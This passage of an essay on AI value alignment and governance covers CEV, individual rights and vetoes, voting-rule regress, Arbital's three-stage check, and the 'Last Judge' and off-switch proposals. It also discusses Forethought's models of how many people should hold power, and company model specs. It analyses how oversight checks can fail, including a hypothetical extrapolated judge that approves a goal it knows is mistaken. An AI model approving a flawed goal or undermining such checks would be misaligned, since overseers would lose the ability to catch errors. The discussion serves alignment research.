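Rights protect a person whatever other people's motives are. A right to control her own body covers torture, unwanted medical treatment and knuckles, and she can know in advance what it covers. But a list of forbidden acts gives her little protection from a very capable system that wants to hurt her, as Cederborg's OldSteve example showed. *a necessary membrane formalism feature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about proposals to draw a protected boundary, or membrane, around each person. If the boundary doesn't cover the moment the AI adopts wishes about Steve, it can't reliably protect him, because the AI may already want to hurt him.

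This is a good argument against relying only on rights, but rights would still help Ines. Most of what could go wrong for her comes from people who want something else and don't notice her, and a right to keep her home protects her well against them. The rule would keep hostile wishes out of the system, and the rights would limit the damage from wishes that get in.

#### A guaranteed minimum

In a rich enough future, guaranteeing everyone a minimum share would use very little of the total resources. Setting aside 1% of the stars in the low estimate would give each living person about 12,000 of them. If the population grew a thousandfold and everyone had an equal claim, each person would still get about 12. A minimum share is the best protection for the farmer, because he gets it whether or not anyone needs his harvest.

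A dividend for citizens lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying it. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's mineral income, as a model of a permanent dividend. But in 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. The paper also discusses universal basic capital, which would give every citizen an ownership stake. A stake is more secure than a payment, since taking property is usually harder than reducing a benefit. But citizens could sell their shares too cheaply and end up with nothing, so a lasting guarantee might have to prevent them from selling every share.

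Money may not replace what people lose along with their work. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments haven't stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties, and notes that work gives people much more than wages. A superintelligence could help them find other things to do, but they may also miss being needed, and no share of the universe's resources, however large, would give them that.

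#### A personal veto

In theory, the strongest protection would let each person block any plan that makes them worse off than they would be without the system. But with billions of people, someone would block nearly every plan. If each of 8.3 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a given plan, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 4,000. Cederborg's example of the fanatic and the heretic suggests that real objections could be much harder to avoid than this calculation assumes.

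Giving Ines a veto over only her own body and home is far more workable. It stops well-meant interference, which Cederborg's rule allows, and it stops the launch site. Its drawback, which his rule mostly avoids, is that Ines could refuse to move unless Marek paid her a thousand times what the house is worth. But his rule lets Ruth buy Marek's approval for her wishes about how he lives. That is harmless if he is comfortable, but if he were starving he might approve of almost anything for a meal, so requiring approval protects people much better once they have a guaranteed minimum.

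Anyone the designers don't count would still be unable to approve or veto anything. Fixed rights are the easiest of the four to extend to them, because the designers could forbid the torture of pigs and digital minds without first working out what a pig would approve of, though they would have to care enough about pigs to write the rule.

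## Who chooses the rule, and who can check it

Ines wants a veto over what happens to her home, Marek would prefer no vetoes, and Ruth thinks her religion's law should decide which vetoes are fair. People who disagree about what to do with the stars are unlikely to agree on a method for deciding, because each person can roughly predict the outcome of each method.

### The regress of rules

Suppose they have three rules to choose from, and each would lead to a different outcome: untouched stars, ordinary settlement, or settlement under religious law. Anyone who cares only about the outcome will rank the rules in the same order as the outcomes. Their majority votes on the outcomes went in a circle, so their majority votes on the rules will too. They could look for a rule for choosing between rules, but they would also judge it by its results.

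The rule a group starts with can also determine which rule it ends up with. Say 60% of people want a simple majority to decide everything and 40% want a two-thirds requirement. If the group starts with simple majority, the 60% can keep it, but if it starts with the two-thirds requirement, they are too few to remove it.

Cederborg, who found the flaw in the moral parliament, argues that a group has no will apart from the rule that somebody picks for it. The five people who ranked three colours earlier choose red under the Borda count and blue under Copeland's rule, and on his view there is no further fact about which colour the group wants. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he makes a similar argument about individuals. He writes that a very large number of procedures could produce an idealised version of a person, and that no AI, however clever, could find the objectively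 correct one because there isn't one. Small details can also matter a great deal. In the parliament, a different tiny group could end up in charge if the delegates of a few people were slightly more willing to compromise.

This seems right about contested questions, but the rules sometimes produce the same result. Adding up utilities, majority voting and bargaining would all lead a system to stop a plague that threatened Ines, Marek and Ruth alike, and it could do so without anyone first settling what a group will is.

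People can also find some rules easier to accept than others without having a group will. Yudkowsky's test, in which he deletes a person's name from their advice, rules out billions of rules of the form "do what I want", but it leaves more than one. A commenter under Arbital's article on CEV imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. The dictator could share out all resources equally or leave everyone's property alone, and people could justifiably object to either.

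Yudkowsky asked whether AI projects that all wanted to avoid a fight would still have anything to fight over. He didn't know, and thought that as long as the projects didn't know either, they could agree not to care. That was reasonable in 2004, but the uncertainty may not last. Marek could probably use a system that extrapolates everyone's volition to find out how well he would do under each rule, and he might do so before agreeing to one.

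### A first rule that people can replace

Yudkowsky's main answer to the regress was to make the first rule temporary. CEV would work out what code people would want the system to run, based on their extrapolated volitions, and the system would then rewrite itself or shut down accordingly. The first rule would have to be good enough to do this well, but it wouldn't have to be the best rule. Different first rules might all lead to the same final rule, or each might lead to a different one that is best by its own standard, much as a vote under simple majority and a vote under the two-thirds requirement would each keep the existing rule. Yudkowsky didn't much mind which happened, so long as people ended up somewhere nice to live, but Ines might mind if only one of the outcomes left the stars untouched.

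He had a similar reason for starting with a collective decision instead of giving each person a separate domain. People who decide together can later choose to separate, but once everyone has a domain, he argued, nobody can rewrite the rules for how domains interact, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. His example is a six-month-old baby, whose mind contains no wish to become an adult human. A system that followed only the baby's volition might help it grow into something else entirely, and its parents would have no say.

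A libertarian reader objected that a collective system could coerce individuals, and said he only wanted people to have rights over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that building those rights in would mean choosing libertarianism for all humanity. He refused to write a bill of rights into the first system, saying that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

But a collective start can be just as hard to undo. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity wanted one thing and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%, and that nothing in CEV prevents this. The 20% couldn't then vote themselves back in. Giving everyone the right to keep their vote in every later revision would prevent this while leaving other questions open. It would also bind people who had good reasons to want a different system. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of mistake, but the risk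 seems worth taking here.

### The three-stage check

Arbital describes a procedure for the case where most people turn out to want something terrible. In the earlier example, 90% of people would happily own artificial people as slaves, and the project's contributors, such as those who built or paid for the system, are horrified. The procedure would go as follows:

1. The system works out what everyone's extrapolated volitions would have it do.
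2. It extrapolates the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can approve or reject the first result, but can't edit it. If they approve, the system carries it out.
3. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again, but drops those who, if they had power over others, would disregard what others want and how they fare. The contributors then vote on the new result, and if they approve, the system carries that out.
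4. If they reject this as well, the system shuts down safely and people think again.

In the first step, the system deletes any worry people have about the check. Otherwise the 90% could work out how much slavery the contributors would tolerate and ask for exactly that much, so the check would shape the result without ever rejecting anything. The system also removes the contributors' strategic considerations. Otherwise, if they scored everyone's result at 60, the fallback at 90 and a shutdown at 0, they would reject everyone's result to get the fallback. Without those considerations, they have to judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow.

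Contributions are awkward to measure. Arbital suggests some mix of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. By the last standard, the contribution of a nurse who gave a tenth of her savings might count for more than that of a billionaire who gave a thousandth of his fortune.

The fallback rests on what the article calls poetic justice. If a man who would have ignored everybody complains that the system is ignoring him, the contributors can ask why they shouldn't treat him as he would have treated them. If someone says fairness requires them to run the fallback even if they hate it, they can similarly reply that the power is their own and that fairness doesn't oblige them to run something they would regret having built.

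This works well against a would-be slave owner but less well with someone like Ruth. With unchecked power, she might impose her religion's law on everyone without asking them, for what she saw as their own good. The article's short summary excludes people who would act unilaterally and without any concern for others, so it doesn't exclude Ruth. Its detailed version excludes those who wouldn't bother to extrapolate other people's volitions "or care about their welfare", which on one reading does exclude her. A great many people with strong religious or political convictions might be close to this line. If the fallback excluded 90% of humanity, about 830 million people would decide for the other 7.5 billion.

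Nobody checks the contributors, either. If they were the ones who wanted slaves, they would approve the first result. But because they can only approve or reject a result, they couldn't demand slaves if the rest of humanity didn't want them. This makes a vote far less dangerous than letting the contributors write the result.

### Looking at the result

The contributors who vote in this procedure are extrapolated versions of real people, and the real people may want to see the result. Looking can catch mistakes, but it also tempts people to replace humanity's wishes with their own. Arbital illustrates the problem with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence that follows CEV. If they look at the result, they will see a future without glorious deaths in battle, and they may be horrified enough to overrule it. If they refuse to look on principle, an error they never noticed may turn their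 world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky thought that any good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify us. He wrote that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. So an inspector's disgust is poor evidence that something has gone wrong, though sometimes it would be the only evidence available. Inspecting a simulated future could also be dangerous, because it might contain things that take over the inspector's mind.

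His compromise was that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers may halt the system before its final launch, which leaves humanity no worse off than before, but they may not adjust a running CEV to get an answer they like.

Programmers who can use an off switch often enough can use it to steer the outcome. Suppose one result in ten would suit them especially well. If they reject the others and start again with a slightly different design each time, their chance of getting such a result is 27% within three tries and 81% within sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one of three equally likely options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. He regarded a project that needed more than three as incompetent, even if it saved the species.

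### One last judge

Yudkowsky suggested, without committing himself to the idea, that a single person could do the inspection. This Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and return a 1 to proceed or a 0 to stop. In Arbital's version, the programmers learn nothing beyond the 0, so they can't use what the judge saw to steer the next attempt. The Arbital article suggests putting a volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

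The explosives would protect the secret, but they give the judge a strong personal reason to answer 1. Someone willing to die to stop a bad future would be an unusual person and a better judge than most. Even without explosives, a judge might approve a doubtful future because it includes a cure for her daughter. Some cases would be too hard for almost anyone to judge. Yudkowsky imagined a libertarian system that has set babies on a path away from humanity, leaving the judge to weigh their parents' grief against wise-sounding arguments for leaving the babies alone.

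Cederborg considers a version in which the judge is an extrapolated person and so understands more. He doesn't oppose the idea, but he thinks it is a bad reason to stop worrying about what goal to give the system. A team might launch only because they trusted the switch, and then the switch might fail. People who were sure of their goal might remove it. Even sensible people might disable it if it kept stopping their launches, because they could reasonably suspect a fault and might take the risk if a rival was about to launch something much worse.

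The switch could also work perfectly and still let a disaster through. Suppose the designers mean to extrapolate Steve, but they misunderstand what a human mind is, and the procedure extrapolates something slightly different. The resulting mind realises that it didn't come from a human, so it is deeply uncomfortable about vetoing anything that humans started. It sees that the goal rests on a mistake and approves it anyway. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't understand the problem; if he did, he wouldn't be working on the project. The AI doesn't object either, because the mistaken procedure is part of what defines its goal.

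Cederborg points out that requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it, as a safeguard, favours a judge like Dave, who approves of any procedure that results in Dave. The requirement could also exclude the judges who are needed most. If the judge's extrapolation and the system's goal share a hidden flaw, a judge who noticed the flaw would disapprove of both and so be excluded.

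Cederborg compares the judge to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous if the driver believes it protects him from everything. Suppose a judge stops nine disasters in ten, and a team that would otherwise wait until the risk of disaster fell to 2% launches at 30% because it has a judge. The judge cuts the risk to 3%, which is still higher than if the team had waited. A judge makes sense only for a team that would have been just as careful without one.

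A judge can even hurt someone like Bill, who has no special connection to the judge and no influence over which wishes about him the system adopts. Some accidents would keep the designers from building a system whose goal includes hurting Bill, and a working judge would prevent those accidents too. If the goal did give Bill that influence, Cederborg thinks a judge might help him, though he doesn't consider the question settled.

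### How many people should hold power

All these checks leave a few people with special power, even if it is only the power to stop. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that about 10,000 to a million people should share power if the aim is to reach one of the best possible futures, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living humans do.

In one of its models, space resources go up for auction. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct goal. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as leaving them untouched, as Ines does. Everyone else cares mainly about nearby space and lets the rest go cheaply. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant resources:

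value = bodhisattvas ÷ (bodhisattvas + rivals)

The table gives the average value for different numbers of powerholders, calculated from this formula on the assumption that rivals are as common as bodhisattvas and that the value is zero if there are neither. In the last column, one person in a million is also a "destroyer", who reduces the value to zero.

| Powerholders | Bodhisattvas 1 in 10,000 | Bodhisattvas 1 in a million | Bodhisattvas 1 in 10,000, with destroyers |
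|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 1% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 9% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 43% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% | 0.002% |

Adding people helps until the group is likely to include at least one bodhisattva or rival. After that, adding more makes the result more predictable but no better on average. Forethought doesn't know how common bodhisattvas are, so it multiplies rough guesses for the share of people who have a strong enough commitment to doing good, the share of those who reflect in the right way, and the share of those who start from the right intuitions. The results range from one in four to one in a million, so adding people keeps improving the average result until the group reaches around a million.

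A second model, about moral public goods, levels off at about the same point. If each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at a fraction m of a dollar spent on their own goal, a deal to fund it is worthwhile only if at least 1/m people take part. Forethought guesses that m lies somewhere between one and a millionth, with every power of ten equally likely. Under that guess, a thousand powerholders would have a 50% chance of being enough, and a million would always be enough.

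The figure of a million depends heavily on that guess. In the earlier example of people who could spend money on copies of themselves or on a shared good, m was one five-billionth, far below the range, and coordination needed more than 5 billion people. If the range extended down to a trillionth, a million people would be enough only half the time, and all 8.3 billion of us 83% of the time.

Other considerations suggest smaller groups. A lone ruler surrounded by flatterers would be bad at reflecting on values, but ten to a hundred independent people may be enough to fix that. Rare value systems might contain insights that others would accept, and adding powerholders, up to about 10,000, makes it more likely that someone will develop them. Larger groups are also more likely to include destroyers. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, which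 makes about 10,000 powerholders the best number in the auction model. But Forethought gives this concern less weight because it doubts that a single person could destroy so much.

Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably above its models' range. Its analysis also leaves out unfairness and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average. People who stage a coup together would resemble one another, so a thousand employees of one laboratory might add little more variety than a few dozen strangers.

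The models are a good argument against rule by a handful of people, but a much weaker one for including everyone, because a million people chosen by lottery, only 0.012% of humanity, would do equally well in them. The models also assume an auction, which lets a tiny minority buy what others don't want. If a majority vote decided what to do with distant space, a few bodhisattvas among a million voters could achieve very little.

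### Who decides at present

A few companies currently write the rules for the most capable AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Its listed authors include several Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. It covers mainline models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

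*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published online by the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic ranks itself above the businesses that build on Claude and above its users. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. The essay adds that setting out those values in such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. A vaguer document would in theory leave more room for debate, but the company would still have to train Claude to behave in some particular way, and outsiders would find it harder to see what that was.

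OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order as the company first, then developers who build products on its models, then users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains some root-level rules, along with defaults that developers or users can override. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, noted that an earlier edition had moved some rules from outside this chain of command to inside it, so whoever holds the company's level of authority can change them. Both companies have asked members of the public about rules for their models but kept the final decision.

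The companies' rules also cover politics and policing. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports on a revised usage policy due to take effect on November 12, 2026. The policy bars people from using Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate or charge. It also drops a blanket ban on personalised messages to voters, but still prohibits deceptive ones. Many people would support both decisions, but voters would normally expect a legislature to make them.

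A government can overrule a company by passing a law, and people can vote that government out. But whichever country passes the law, most of the people a superintelligence would affect can't vote there. And a law that requires developers to test their systems or report accidents makes those systems safer but doesn't decide whose wishes they serve.

### Systems that follow instructions

None of these documents instructs a model to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and act on it. Developers sell systems that do what customers ask, within limits, and it is reasonable to expect the first superintelligence to come from the same line of products. This is the main reason to think an instruction-following system is more likely than one built to act on CEV.

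Building a limited system first would probably be safer too. Arbital points out that even phrases like "know more" are complicated and depend on values, so designers might first need a system that understands what people mean, and then have to explain CEV to it. That system would also depend on another one for learning goals. Getting all of this right on the first attempt seems improbable, which is another reason for the article's advice to start with a limited system, at least if the technology is 20 years away or less. An operator can correct a limited system when it misunderstands an order, but with an open-ended goal, there might be no chance to correct even the first misunderstanding.

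But this protects everybody else only if the operator is decent. Whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence would no longer have to rely on soldiers and officials who might refuse. In Forethought's auction model, if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a single randomly chosen powerholder achieves an average of 0.01% of the possible value. Someone who fights their way to the top may well be worse than a randomly chosen person.

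One remedy is a system that obeys within limits. Claude's constitution tells Claude to prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight over its broader ethical values, but also to avoid clearly unethical actions. It acknowledges that if Claude always submitted to Anthropic's control, Claude's good behaviour would depend on Anthropic's. A system that refuses to help with a coup is much safer for the public than one that obeys, provided the plotters can't retrain it first. But the power to retrain it also lets honest people correct its mistakes.

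People could also divide the right to give instructions. Ines, Marek and Ruth might each hold a key to the system. If it needs all three keys, Ines can keep the stars untouched forever by never turning hers. If it needs only two, Marek and Ruth can settle the stars without her. The three could require two keys for curing a disease and all three for launching settlers, since launches are harder to undo. Changing these requirements would also have to take all three keys, or any two people could remove the third person's protection.
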